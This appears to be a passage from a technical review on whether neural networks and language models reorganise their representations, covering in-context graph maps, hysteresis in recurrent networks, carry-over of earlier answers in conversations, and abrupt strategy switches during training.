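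If fruit counts as +1 and things that fly count as −1, the four-word line becomes +1, −1, +1, −1. Replacing each value with the midpoint between it and the average of its neighbours turns all four into zero. The same step turns a difference between the two halves of the line (+1, +1, −1, −1) into 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, so most of that difference remains. Repeated averaging could therefore both weaken the old meanings and bring out the map.

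Park and colleagues proposed that the model runs an internal process that minimises the energy. Yang and colleagues argue instead that the energy falls as a by-product of the averaging. They assume the attention patterns without explaining how training produces them, although the assumed patterns cover more than 70 per cent of the attention connections they measured in real models. Their theory does not require a sudden step.

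### Does the arrangement do any work?

A by-product of copying could still affect later layers. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the first two or three principal components of the last word's activation to match those of a different word, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the ring, it was a neighbour in 20 per cent of cases with no change, 61 per cent with two components changed and 77 per cent with three. On the grid, the figures were 17, 57 and 68 per cent.

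Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the arrangement instead. Using ten random walks with the same words in the same places, Ransome found the three directions that captured most of the grid and deleted them from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7 per cent. Switching off 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 per cent, and deleting the grid directions as well reduced it to 20 per cent, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the arrangement is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads help the model.

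Both experiments have the same weakness. The directions along which the words differ most also help the model tell the words apart. If an intervention makes "apple" look like "bird" to the later layers, an induction head may retrieve the words that followed "bird" without using any map. Deleting the directions could also make the words harder to distinguish and so interfere with copying. Three random directions out of 4,096 are a poor control for this because they will contain very little of the difference between the words.

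Ransome also found that the grid occupied almost unrelated directions when the same words were in different places. Mixing would produce this result, because each word's vector would then contain different neighbours.

### Two graphs in one text

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) replied to Arditi. They gave Llama-3.1-8B texts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When each graph supplied about half of the text, PCA plots showed both structures, in separate components. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two.

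That does not necessarily follow. Principal components are always at right angles to one another, so the right angle between the two structures is not a finding in itself. Simple mixing might also preserve both structures, because a pattern that varies slowly around the ring may be almost unrelated to one that varies slowly across the grid. Applying Arditi's mixing step to random vectors, with half of each word's neighbours from each graph, would test whether mixing alone produces two separate structures.

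The study presents the change in energy as evidence that geometry and behaviour develop together, but its measurements do not support this. For the ring, the normalised energy went from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with a margin of 0.076. Lower values mean a better match, so the average match got slightly worse. Random vectors would score about 1.07, which suggests that there was some structure at both lengths but no measurable improvement with more context. The study also fits a version of the belief-dynamics formula to the model's accuracy, but in one condition a constant reached the limit of its permitted range.

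The interventions are more informative. The researchers made 200 pairs of texts that ended in the same word, with one text in each pair from the grid and the other from the ring. They copied the activation at that last word from one text into the other and measured how far the model's logits moved towards the word's neighbours in the source text's graph, where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change of preference. They also looked separately at transitions that never occurred in the receiving text.

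| Layer | Share of the preference transferred | Logit contrast for transitions absent from the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues take the last column as evidence against copying, since the model came to favour steps it could not have copied from the receiving text. But the patched activation came from a run on the other text, where those steps may well have occurred. An induction head could have retrieved the right neighbours in that run, and the patch would have transferred its result. The near-perfect transfer at layer 30 is also unsurprising, because the model has only 32 layers and the last word's activation at that point almost determines the output.

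Steering avoids part of this problem because it does not transplant an activation from a particular text. The researchers computed a grid-minus-ring vector from the last-word activations in 1,000 texts of each kind and added it to new ring texts. At the greatest strength, adding the vector recovered 0.449 of the difference in preference between the two graphs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed from shuffled labels recovered −0.006. The model therefore seems to carry some general signal of which graph it is following.

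Neither control excludes a simpler explanation. A walk on a grid visits the inner words more often than the corner words, whereas a walk on a ring visits all words equally often. If the words kept the same places in every text, the steering vector might only make the inner words more likely, which would favour grid neighbours because inner words are overrepresented among them. Checking whether steering favours neighbours of the current word over neighbours of other words would settle this. Steering also had much less effect on transitions that were absent from the text. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure operate in parallel.

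Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) test unseen transitions more cleanly in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They used a hidden four-by-four grid with four possible words at each place, and left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the text. After a long context, Gemma-2-27B still gave these neighbours higher logits than words from elsewhere, which copying exact word pairs cannot explain. The improvement over a short context was 2.2 standard deviations for the omitted pairs, compared with 2.7 for ordinary transitions.

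But the four words for each place came from one category, such as animals or food. If food words had often followed animal words, the model could have predicted an unseen animal–food pair by copying that pattern between categories. Using unrelated words for each place would rule out this explanation.

### Tasks that copying cannot solve

A model with a usable map should be able to do more with it than name the next word. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words with four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. They call a representation inert in a given context if a probe can detect it but it doesn't causally affect the model's response.

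Their first experiment changed only the format. When the random walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in a new turn, they struggled, although the words' activations matched the graph just as well. Copying would explain the difference. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them, but in the second format the token before the answer is a formatting marker instead of a word from the walk, such as "apple".

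In the second experiment, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Two-step moves like this never occur as consecutive words in the walk. The best accuracy on the 16-word grid was about 40 per cent. It was about the same for a rule of one step down, where choosing a random neighbour from the walk would give 33 per cent. When the researchers listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk.

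GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which could reason in text before answering, did better on the lines but failed on the grids. These models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Demonstrations can reduce this failure even in small models. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 complete demonstrations before the test. Each contained a random walk over a graph with its own assignment of words, followed by a two-step rule and its answers. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. Demonstrations had not helped in Lepori and colleagues' earlier study, but it used at most three.

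Matsutani and colleagues then asked what had changed inside three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A probe could recover the links between words equally well with and without demonstrations, and the normalised energy stayed about the same. But the demonstrations moved this information to a different set of directions in the activations, so probes trained with demonstrations failed on activations from runs without them.

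Erasing the map also lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions did, and this difference was larger with demonstrations than without. To erase the map, the researchers repeatedly trained a probe and removed the directions it used. They matched the random removals to these in the number of directions and the size of the change, which makes this a better control than Ransome's. However, the control does not cover other information relevant to the task, such as which word is which. The researchers describe the use of the map as partial, and note that the models also learned shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely candidates.

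The demonstrations move the words' arrangement to where later layers can make more use of it. This result does not fit neatly into any of the three explanations for a change of answer. It is not strictly a reorganisation, because the words' positions relative to one another stay roughly the same. It is not purely a readout change either, because the demonstrations come before the walk and alter the activations that later layers read.

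### Where the dispute stands

Everyone in the dispute accepts that context can change the distances between words in a model's activations. This counts as a reorganisation only if later computation uses the new distances, though using them for graph tracing alone would be enough. Because a model can solve graph tracing by copying, without a map, the clearest evidence of use comes from tasks that require more than copying. Models mostly fail those tasks without demonstrations, and the new arrangement then looks largely like a by-product of mixing. There is reasonable evidence that models make some use of it when they are given demonstrations.

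The claim that the reorganisation is sudden has much weaker support. The sharpest change is a bend in the accuracy curve, and the best available theory describes a gradual process.

The missing experiment would move a word to a new place on the map while leaving the model able to recognise it. If the model then predicted the word's new neighbours, it would be using the map. If it kept predicting the words that had followed the original word in the text, copying would be enough to explain its predictions.

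## Can a network hold on to one category and then switch by its own dynamics?

A feedforward network cannot hold on to a category and then switch by its own dynamics, because it keeps no activations from one picture to the next and so always gives the same picture the same probabilities. A recurrent network also receives its own previous activations, so its answer can depend on what came earlier.

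### One unit with feedback

A single unit is enough to show how this works. Let *x* be its activation, with negative values standing for "duck" and positive values for "rabbit", and let *I* be the evidence for "rabbit" in the picture. The activation changes over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \tanh(gx + I)$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The term −*x* pulls the activation back towards zero, while *gx* feeds the activation back into the unit with strength *g*. The activation stops changing when *x* = tanh(*gx* + *I*).

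With *g* = 2 and balanced evidence (*I* = 0), the unit has three resting points: −0.96, 0 and +0.96. A small push away from 0 grows, but the unit returns to either of the other two after a small push, which makes them attractors. Because it has two attractors, the unit stays with whichever category it already has.

Strong enough evidence removes one of the two attractors. An attractor disappears when *g*(1 − *x*²) falls to 1, which for *g* = 2 happens at *x* = ±0.707. Putting those values back into the equation gives *I* = ±0.533, so both attractors exist only between these two levels of evidence. The table shows where the unit rests during a very slow sweep of the evidence.

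| Evidence *I* | *g* = 2, sweeping up | *g* = 2, sweeping down | *g* = 1, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.99 | −0.99 | −0.91 |
| −0.4 | −0.98 | 0.87 | −0.85 |
| 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.87 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

As *I* increases, the unit stays at "duck" until *I* reaches +0.533, where its activation jumps from −0.71 to +0.99. As *I* decreases, the unit stays at "rabbit" until *I* reaches −0.533. This is hysteresis, which *Positive hysteresis in emotion recognition* (Verdade, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) defines as an output that depends on the direction in which a control parameter changes. With *g* = 1, each level of evidence has one resting point, and both sweeps change category at zero. The curve is still steep there, with *x* going from about −0.3 to +0.3 as *I* moves from −0.01 to +0.01, so a steep curve alone is not evidence of hysteresis.

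At *g* = 2, the activation itself jumps while the evidence barely changes, so this isn't a simple threshold crossing. But the weights stay the same, and a single unit has no relations between representations that could reorganise.

*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) derives a similar feedback loop inside larger networks, where a router sends each input to one of several subnetworks. If the router reinforces an existing imbalance faster than regularisation corrects it, the imbalance persists until something pushes the system past the point where the corresponding attractor vanishes.

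### Hysteresis or delay?

A system that responds slowly will switch late in both directions, even without feedback. With *g* = 0, the unit's activation trails the evidence by about one unit of time. If *I* changes by 0.1 per unit of time, the category changes at about +0.1 as *I* rises and −0.1 as it falls. Halving the speed of the sweep halves the gap between these two points. With *g* = 2, slowing the sweep shrinks the gap only towards 1.07, the distance between the two values of *I* at which an attractor disappears.

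*Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) notes that, in a sweep of finite speed, the switch need not happen where the attractor disappears, and that having several resting states does not guarantee observable hysteresis.

Noise is one reason for that, and it also means the slowest sweep is not always best. Random fluctuations can knock the state out of an attractor that still exists, and a slow sweep gives them more chances to do so. *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* tested people watching faint objects and repeated the last contrast level of a rising series. The repetitions gave people more opportunities to switch from not seeing the object to seeing it, and hysteresis shrank. An experimenter should therefore sweep at several speeds.

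*Spatially dynamic binaural cues have a larger influence on auditory stream segregation* suggests also checking whether the effect is strongest for the most ambiguous stimuli, as it was for the study's listeners. A uniform delay in responding would affect the whole range of stimuli equally.

Trained image classifiers show hysteresis too. In *Recurrent processing improves occluded object recognition and gives rise to perceptual hysteresis*, Ernst, Burwick and Triesch (2021) trained small networks to recognise partly hidden objects, such as a handwritten digit behind other digits. The recurrent networks had connections within a layer, connections back from a higher layer, or both, and all of them showed hysteresis when given ambiguous stimuli over time. During training they received the same still image at every time step, so they had not learned to hold on to a category from changing sequences.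 Holding each image until the activations settled would show how much of the hysteresis was delay.

### A trained network that switches earlier at higher gain

Recurrent networks do not always hold on to a category for longer when their units respond more strongly. Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling*, trained 50 networks of 40 units each. In every network, 32 units could only excite others and eight could only inhibit them. In each trial, the evidence shifted steadily from entirely favouring one category to entirely favouring the other over one simulated second. The network had to report at every moment which category had more evidence, and after training it was right about 97 per cent of the time.

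The researchers then changed the gain (the slope of each unit's response to its total input) without retraining the networks. Across gains from 0.5 to 1.5, higher gain led to earlier switches. In a second version, gain rose whenever the network's output was uncertain and then decayed. Switches came earlier when uncertainty raised the gain more strongly.

In the one-unit example, by contrast, higher gain delays the switch. Raising *g* from 1.5 to 2 to 3 moves the upward switching point from 0.21 to 0.53 to 1.30. Gain in the trained networks multiplies the outside input as well as the feedback, but that does not explain the difference. If *g* multiplies both in the one-unit example, the switching point still rises, from 0.14 to 0.27 to 0.43.

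The larger networks can switch because they have inhibition, whereas the single unit can only support its current state. Training divided these networks into two clusters of excitatory units, one for each category, with inhibitory units that suppressed one cluster or the other. The network quickly settled into a fixed state when the evidence was clear, but when the evidence was balanced, its activity oscillated and often failed to settle even after ten seconds. At high gain, the oscillations were large enough to silence the active cluster and then, about a fifth of a second later, boost the other one. Higher gain therefore strengthened both the process that maintained the first category and the process that ended it.

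The effects of removing units support this explanation. Removing the inhibitory units that suppressed the initially active cluster made the switch much later. Removing those that suppressed the other cluster delayed the switch only slightly, but higher gain no longer made it earlier. The task probably contributed as well, because keeping the first answer past the midpoint was an error, so training discouraged it.

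### Speed, energy and the human data

Wainstein and colleagues summarised each network's activity by its position along the first principal component, which captured about 81 per cent of the variance. When uncertainty raised the gain strongly, the activity's speed along this component peaked sharply at the switch. When uncertainty had only a weak effect on gain, the change was more gradual.

They also described the activity as movement over an energy landscape. The energy of a state or a movement is −ln *p*, where *p* is its estimated probability, so rare states and movements have high energy. At higher gain, large movements became more common, so their energy fell. The researchers call this a flattening of the landscape. This energy is a statistical summary, not a quantity the network computes. A network that makes large movements more often has a flatter landscape by definition, so the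 speed and energy results are not fully independent.

Researchers next looked for similar changes in 35 people, who watched series of 15 drawings in which one object gradually became another, such as a plane turning into a shark. Their pupils began to widen about three pictures before they reported the new object, and were widest at the switch. Larger pupils were also associated with earlier switches. These results fit the model, because pupil size is an indirect sign of noradrenaline release, and noradrenaline may raise the gain of neurons. But a change of stimulus category can itself widen the pupil, and the experiment did not manipulate noradrenaline.

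A separate group of 17 people did a similar task in a brain scanner. One widespread pattern of brain activity changed fastest at the reported switch, and its energy per unit of displacement was lowest there. Displacement was also greatest at the switch, so part of that drop comes simply from dividing by a larger number. The human data are consistent with the networks' behaviour, but they do not show that the brain switches through the same oscillations.

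### Switching while the input stays the same

In these experiments the evidence changed during each trial, but a person looking at the Necker cube switches between interpretations while the image stays the same. Models of this switching usually combine mutual inhibition, adaptation and noise (*Long-term priors influence visual perception through recruitment of long-range feedback*). Two groups of units suppress each other, so only one dominates at a time. Adaptation gradually weakens the dominant group until the other can take over, and noise can trigger the switch sooner. *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity* fitted such models to 24 sets of human data. For 21 of them, the fitted settings fell within the same narrow range, in which a percept is fairly stable but still sensitive to changes in the input.

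A network can hold on to one category and then switch to another without noise. In *A Neural Chaos Model of Multistable Perception*, Nagao, Nishimura and Matsui stored two readings of an ambiguous pattern in a network of 156 units, each of which became harder to activate after it had been active. The network was chaotic, meaning that its rules contained no randomness but tiny differences in its state grew quickly. Under a constant input, it stayed near one reading for a while, then switched. In 200,000 steps it stayed at one of the readings 1,257 separate times, and the durations of these stays followed a gamma distribution, as human durations approximately do. Adding noise to a simpler network without chaos did not produce sudden alternation, but this is weak evidence about models that combine noise with adaptation.

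*Rhythmic inhibition allows neural networks to search for maximally consistent states* (Mostafa, Müller and Indiveri, 2015) describes another deterministic network that can alternate. It consists of small circuits that each choose one of several options. Inhibition repeatedly shuts down each circuit at a slightly different rhythm, so the order in which the circuits influence one another's next choice keeps changing. If some combination of choices satisfies all the learned constraints, the network finds it and stays there, as it did with a hard Sudoku puzzle. If the input is ambiguous and no combination satisfies them all, the network keeps moving between the best ones.

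How long each reading lasts can help distinguish such models. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) treats a Necker cube switch as a random jump within an unchanged energy landscape, and garden path reanalysis as a change in the landscape itself. For the cube, it predicts that one long stay will tend to follow another. Nagao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the lengths of successive stays in their network. If the answers were random and independent, very short stays would be the most common, unlike in either model.

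### Sweeping a language model in both directions

Liaci, Fischer and colleagues (2018) provide a template in *Positive and negative hysteresis effects for the perception of geometric and emotional ambiguities*. They showed people nine versions of a cube drawing, ranging from one clear orientation to the other, in rising, falling and random order. The hysteresis distance is the midpoint of the rising response curve minus the midpoint of the falling one. It was positive for the cubes, meaning people kept their first reading too long. It was negative for nine versions of the Mona Lisa, ranging from sad to happy, meaning people switched too early.

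A language model that accepts pictures can be shown the same series, from duck to rabbit and back, in one conversation. An ordinary transformer's only running state is activations that it could recompute from the conversation so far. The series therefore needs a second run, with each picture in a new conversation, to show how the model answers without history.

| Presentation | If only the current picture matters | If the model tends to repeat earlier answers |
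|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | One switching point | The same switching point |
| One conversation, duck to rabbit | The same point | A point nearer the clear rabbit |
| One conversation, rabbit to duck | The same point | A point nearer the clear duck |
| One conversation, random order | The same point | No consistent shift if the effects of history balance out |
| One conversation, earlier answers removed | The same point | A smaller gap between the two directions |

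A simple calculation shows how earlier answers in a transcript can produce behaviour that looks like an attractor's. Suppose the picture alone gives a logit difference of *s* in favour of "rabbit", and the previous answer adds *c* if it was "rabbit" and subtracts *c* if it was "duck". With *c* = 1, the answer changes to "rabbit" at *s* = +1 as *s* rises and back to "duck" at *s* = −1 as *s* falls, much as in the unit with *g* = 2. With *c* = −1, the model tends to give the opposite of its last answer. Showing it the same balanced picture repeatedly would then give "duck", "rabbit", "duck", "rabbit", which someone could easily mistake for spontaneous switching.

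To find out which part of the history affects the switching point, an experimenter can keep the earlier pictures and change only the recorded answers. If the switching point moves with the altered answers, the model is responding to those answers. The experimenter can also paste the whole original history into a new request. The loop should reappear, apart from small variations in the service's arithmetic, because the model carries forward only the text and pictures.

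### What existing experiments show about carry-over

Few researchers, if any, have run this full test on an ambiguous picture. Takatsuki and colleagues processed every combination of picture and prompt independently, and in September 2026 they listed whether responses depend on earlier presentations as a question for future work. The closest evidence comes from studies of how a model's answers affect its later ones.

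Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured a term much like *c* in 22 open models with up to 73 billion parameters. Each model received a question such as "Is chess a sport?", with "Yes" or "No" already filled in as its answer, and then a different question about chess. The two versions differed only in that one token, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer. Removing a single direction from the activations over a range of layers left at most 17 per cent of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it.

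The sign of the effect was less consistent. A fixed push along this direction moved the second answer the opposite way for 14 to 49 per cent of questions in three instruction-tuned models, and for 96 per cent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. In that model, changing only the system prompt could reverse the sign. Hysteresis could therefore occur in either direction, and experimenters should repeat the sweep with another system prompt.

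Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested longer histories by asking 12 models for verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The average shift was about five percentage points, and roughly twice that for items the model was already uncertain about. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, so even a short morph series could produce the full effect.

Temkit describes the shift as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but the average score was −0.054, and in the study's own formula a positive score means conforming to them. The direction of the effect is therefore less clear than its size, and the direction determines whether the hysteresis is positive or negative.

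Persistence in the answers can also come from the order of the questions. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) recorded whether a behaviour such as refusal or hallucination occurred at each turn of a conversation. They added the probability that a behaviour present at one turn would occur again at the next to the probability that an absent behaviour would stay absent. They expected a total of 1 if nothing carried over between turns, but the average was 1.31. However, they had placed similar questions next to each other, which can produce similar behaviour even if earlier turns have no influence.

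A morph series has the same problem in an extreme form. Seven "duck" answers followed by eight "rabbit" answers give a total of 1.86, even if each picture was shown in its own conversation. Detecting carry-over requires comparing the sweeps with each other, or comparing runs with and without history.

Keeping earlier replies in the conversation can also make a model less responsive to what it is shown. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), removing those replies made the final answers of all seven video models tested more sensitive to the frames. Planting a consistent wrong answer in the history lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in GPT-4.1 and 28.9 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Replacing earlier replies with "Noted." helped four of six models, but Kimi-VL-A3B copied the word as its final answer to about two-thirds of the questions. Because a neutral replacement can fail as a control in this way, it is useful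 to test deleting the replies as well.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) already compares independent requests with requests whose prompts include the model's own previous trials. This comparison would be straightforward to extend to a morph series run in both directions.

In agents, persistence can come from stored notes. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent an external emotional state that decayed slowly. The area between its decline and recovery was zero without the stored state and rose to 21.19 with the slowest-changing version. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an agent whose behaviour did not return to normal after an edit to its self-description was reversed. Its memory may have carried the change forward, or the extra edit made to reverse the first may itself have disturbed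 the responses. Clearing the memory as well as reversing the edit would help separate these explanations.

How long a change lasts can depend on how much text the system keeps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini its own output and inserted up to 400 tokens of new text. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, the largest insertion durably moved about 36 per cent of runs away from their original pattern. When it kept the full history, the same insertion moved about half. Random sampling alone made identical runs without any insertion end in different patterns about 35 per cent of the time. A single changed ending is therefore weak evidence of a switch between attractors.

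Earlier inputs can still affect a model even when its current answer doesn't show it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave a language model 1,000 numbers centred on 300, followed by numbers centred on 700. The average of its predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread took longer to settle. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) finds that two contexts can lead to the same prediction but different reactions to new evidence. Once a rising and a falling sweep reach the same answer for the same picture, the experimenter should therefore add the same few pictures to both conversations and compare how quickly the answers change.

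## Can training abruptly change how a network categorises the same input?

A network may suddenly change how it categorises the same input, even though each training step usually changes its weights only slightly. Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, studied such changes in 99 people and 99 small networks that learned the same task.

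### A rule that appears without warning

People saw a cloud of 200 moving dots, either orange or purple, and pressed one of two keys. Each key was correct for two directions of motion, which people had to learn from feedback. The colour was random for the first 400 trials. After that, each colour always matched its own key, but people were not told. In the hardest trials only 5 per cent of the dots moved together, and before the change people got about 60 per cent of these trials right. Anyone who found the colour rule could suddenly answer them correctly.

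The networks received motion and colour as two numbers, *x<sub>m</sub>* and *x<sub>c</sub>*, each positive for one key and negative for the other. The sign of the output determined the answer:

$$\text{output} = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \eta$$

Each input has a weight *w* and a second learned multiplier *g*, called a gate. η is a small amount of random noise. Training reduces the squared error plus an L1 regularisation penalty of λ(|*g<sub>m</sub>*| + |*g<sub>c</sub>*|), which applies to the gates but not the weights. The penalty pushes each gate towards zero by the same amount at every step, however small the gate is.

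If *e* is the correct answer (+1 or −1) minus the output, the colour weight and gate change after each trial by

$$\Delta w_c = \alpha\, x_c\, g_c\, e + \xi_w, \qquad \Delta g_c = \alpha\, x_c\, w_c\, e - \alpha\lambda\,\text{sign}(g_c) + \xi_g$$

The learning rate α was 0.6 throughout, and λ was 0.07. The ξ terms are fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The equations for motion have the same form.

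### Why the change can come late

The weight's update is proportional to the gate, and the gate's update is proportional to the weight. When both are small, both learn slowly, but growth in either one speeds up the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved this problem without the penalty or the noise. If the two multipliers start out equal, their product *u* approaches its target *s* according to

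$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where τ sets the time scale. A single weight would instead follow τ *du*/*dt* = *s* − *u*. The table compares the two for *s* = 1 and τ = 1, with both multipliers starting at 0.01, as in Löwe and colleagues' networks.

| Time | Single weight | Product of two multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
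| 5 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Both take 2.2 units of time to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the target, but the product first takes 3.5 units to reach 10 per cent. If the multipliers start at 0.001, that wait grows to 5.8 units, while the rise still takes 2.2. A longer wait makes the rise look more sudden on a graph of the whole training run, although the learning rate never changes.

The L1 penalty adds a threshold that the size of the colour weight must exceed for the gate to grow. The colour input had an average size of 0.22. If motion doesn't help, *e* is close to 1, so a colour weight of size *w* raises the gate by 0.6 × 0.22 × *w* per trial, while the penalty lowers it by 0.042. The threshold is therefore about 0.32, or 0.64 if motion already supplies half of the answer. (The gate can also be negative, so only the size of the weight matters.) Below the threshold, the gate stays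 near zero and the colour input barely changes the weight.

Noise can still move the colour weight. Random steps of 0.05 add up to about 1.4 over the 800 trials before colour became useful, so some networks had a large colour weight by then and others did not. The weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched abruptly and 0.4 in the rest, while the colour gates were close to zero in both groups.

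Colour had always been random up to that point, so these large weights came from noise and could not reflect the rule, although Löwe and colleagues call them "silent knowledge" of colour. To test whether the weights mattered, the researchers set those of 99 new networks to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched. The share that switched rose from 46.5 to 70.7 per cent, which is good evidence that large weights make a switch more likely but do not guarantee it.

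### How many people and networks switched

To detect switches, the researchers fitted a sigmoid to each learner's accuracy on the hardest trials and calculated the slope at its midpoint. They counted a switch as abrupt if this slope was steeper than any in a control group for which colour stayed random.

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before the switch | 62% | 66% |
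| Accuracy just after it | 83% | 86% |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |

The threshold was easier for people to pass than for networks because the human control group had only 20 members, compared with 99 control networks. Even so, chance alone would put only about five people and one network above it. Of the 49 people who switched abruptly, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour. Another 18 people said they had used colour but did not switch abruptly. The results apply only to people who had learned the motion task well, because the researchers excluded 96 others who did not reach 85 per cent accuracy on its easier trials.

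No network switched abruptly without noise in the updates. The share of networks that did so rose with the amount of noise and eventually reached 100 per cent. Noise in the colour weight and gate was enough to cause abrupt switches, but noise in the motion weight and gate was not. A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later.

The type of penalty also mattered. L2 regularisation pushes a gate towards zero in proportion to the gate's size, so the push weakens as the gate shrinks and cannot hold it at zero. Networks with L2 regularisation also improved abruptly, but they did not split into those that switched and those that did not, and their delays varied much less. They performed better overall because they all found the colour rule sooner. Of 99 larger networks with 48 hidden units and L1 regularisation, 18 switched abruptly.

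The similar counts, 49 people and 46 networks, are weak evidence that people and networks learn in the same way, because changing the noise level can make any share of the networks switch, from none to all. The paper also reports that nearly all networks switch at a noise level of about 0.05, but the main experiment used that level and fewer than half switched. The exact relation between noise and switching is therefore unclear.

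Evidence about regularisation in people is indirect. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, tested 90 people before and after a 20-minute nap. Reaching N2 sleep made insight more likely, but reaching only the lighter N1 stage did not. Sleep could affect insight in many ways, so this result doesn't show that regularisation is responsible.

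### Reorganisation or readout change?

By the end of training, the networks that had switched had an average colour gate of 0.7 and a motion gate of 0.2. The other networks had a colour gate of 0.07 and a motion gate of 0.5. In the networks that switched, a different input had come to determine the category, although the weights and gates had changed in small steps. The colour gate averaged only 0.2 at the fitted switch point, so much of its growth came after the steepest change in accuracy. Accuracy stops rising once the colour signal clearly exceeds the noise, even if the gate keeps growing.

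Whether this counts as a reorganisation depends on what one takes the internal representation to be. Suppose it consists of the inputs multiplied by their gates, and that motion and colour are equally strong, at ±0.22. With gates of 0.5 for motion and 0 for colour, two clouds that differ only in motion are 0.22 apart, and two that differ only in colour are at the same point. With gates of 0.2 for motion and 0.7 for colour, these distances become 0.09 and 0.31. The grouping of the clouds has changed from motion to colour, and the output uses the new grouping.

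But the representation could equally be defined as the inputs multiplied by their weights, with the gates applied afterwards. With an average colour weight of 1.2, the two colours are then already 0.53 apart when the rule appears. The gate starts to let this difference through, so the change is in the readout. Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so no measurement of this network's answers can distinguish the two descriptions. Löwe and colleagues describe the model both as lacking "restructuring" and as showing that fast restructuring can occur in a simple network.

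Once the rule was in place, colour and motion always indicated the same key. Testing clouds in which they indicated different keys would show directly which one determined the category. Distinguishing a reorganisation from a readout change requires a network with a real hidden layer.

### Broad categories before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analysed such a network. The network learned the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as that animals can move and that only the canary can fly. It was linear, meaning its layers only multiplied and added. Under certain assumptions, including small initial weights, each distinction between the items follows the same delayed S-shaped curve as the product in the table.

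The strength *s* of a distinction depends on how much of the training data it explains. Suppose *s* is 2 for animals versus plants and 1 for birds versus fish, and the network's learned strength starts at 0.0001 for both. The first distinction is half learned at time 2.5 and the second at 4.6. In between, the canary and the salmon have nearly the same hidden vector. The vectors then move apart, and the output layer uses the difference to assign them different properties.

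This is a reorganisation by the definition used so far, because the distances between several items change and later computation depends on those distances. It also happens in stages, with long waits between faster changes. In the earlier paper, Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network on one task, but they expected the similarity to depend on the problem.

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that change category during training. Their task used eight drawings of bugs with three features, such as wing shape. One feature gave the correct category for six bugs and the wrong one for the other two. These two exceptions are ambiguous in the sense that the most useful feature points to one category and the combination of features points to the other.

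The researchers trained networks with 32 hidden units on the same 240-trial sequences that they gave to 207 people. When the bugs appeared in random order, people and networks both first categorised the exceptions by the simple rule. People got 44 per cent of the exceptions right in the first 48 trials, which is below chance. The networks' average accuracy on the exceptions fell to the same level around trial 70 and stayed below chance until trial 139.

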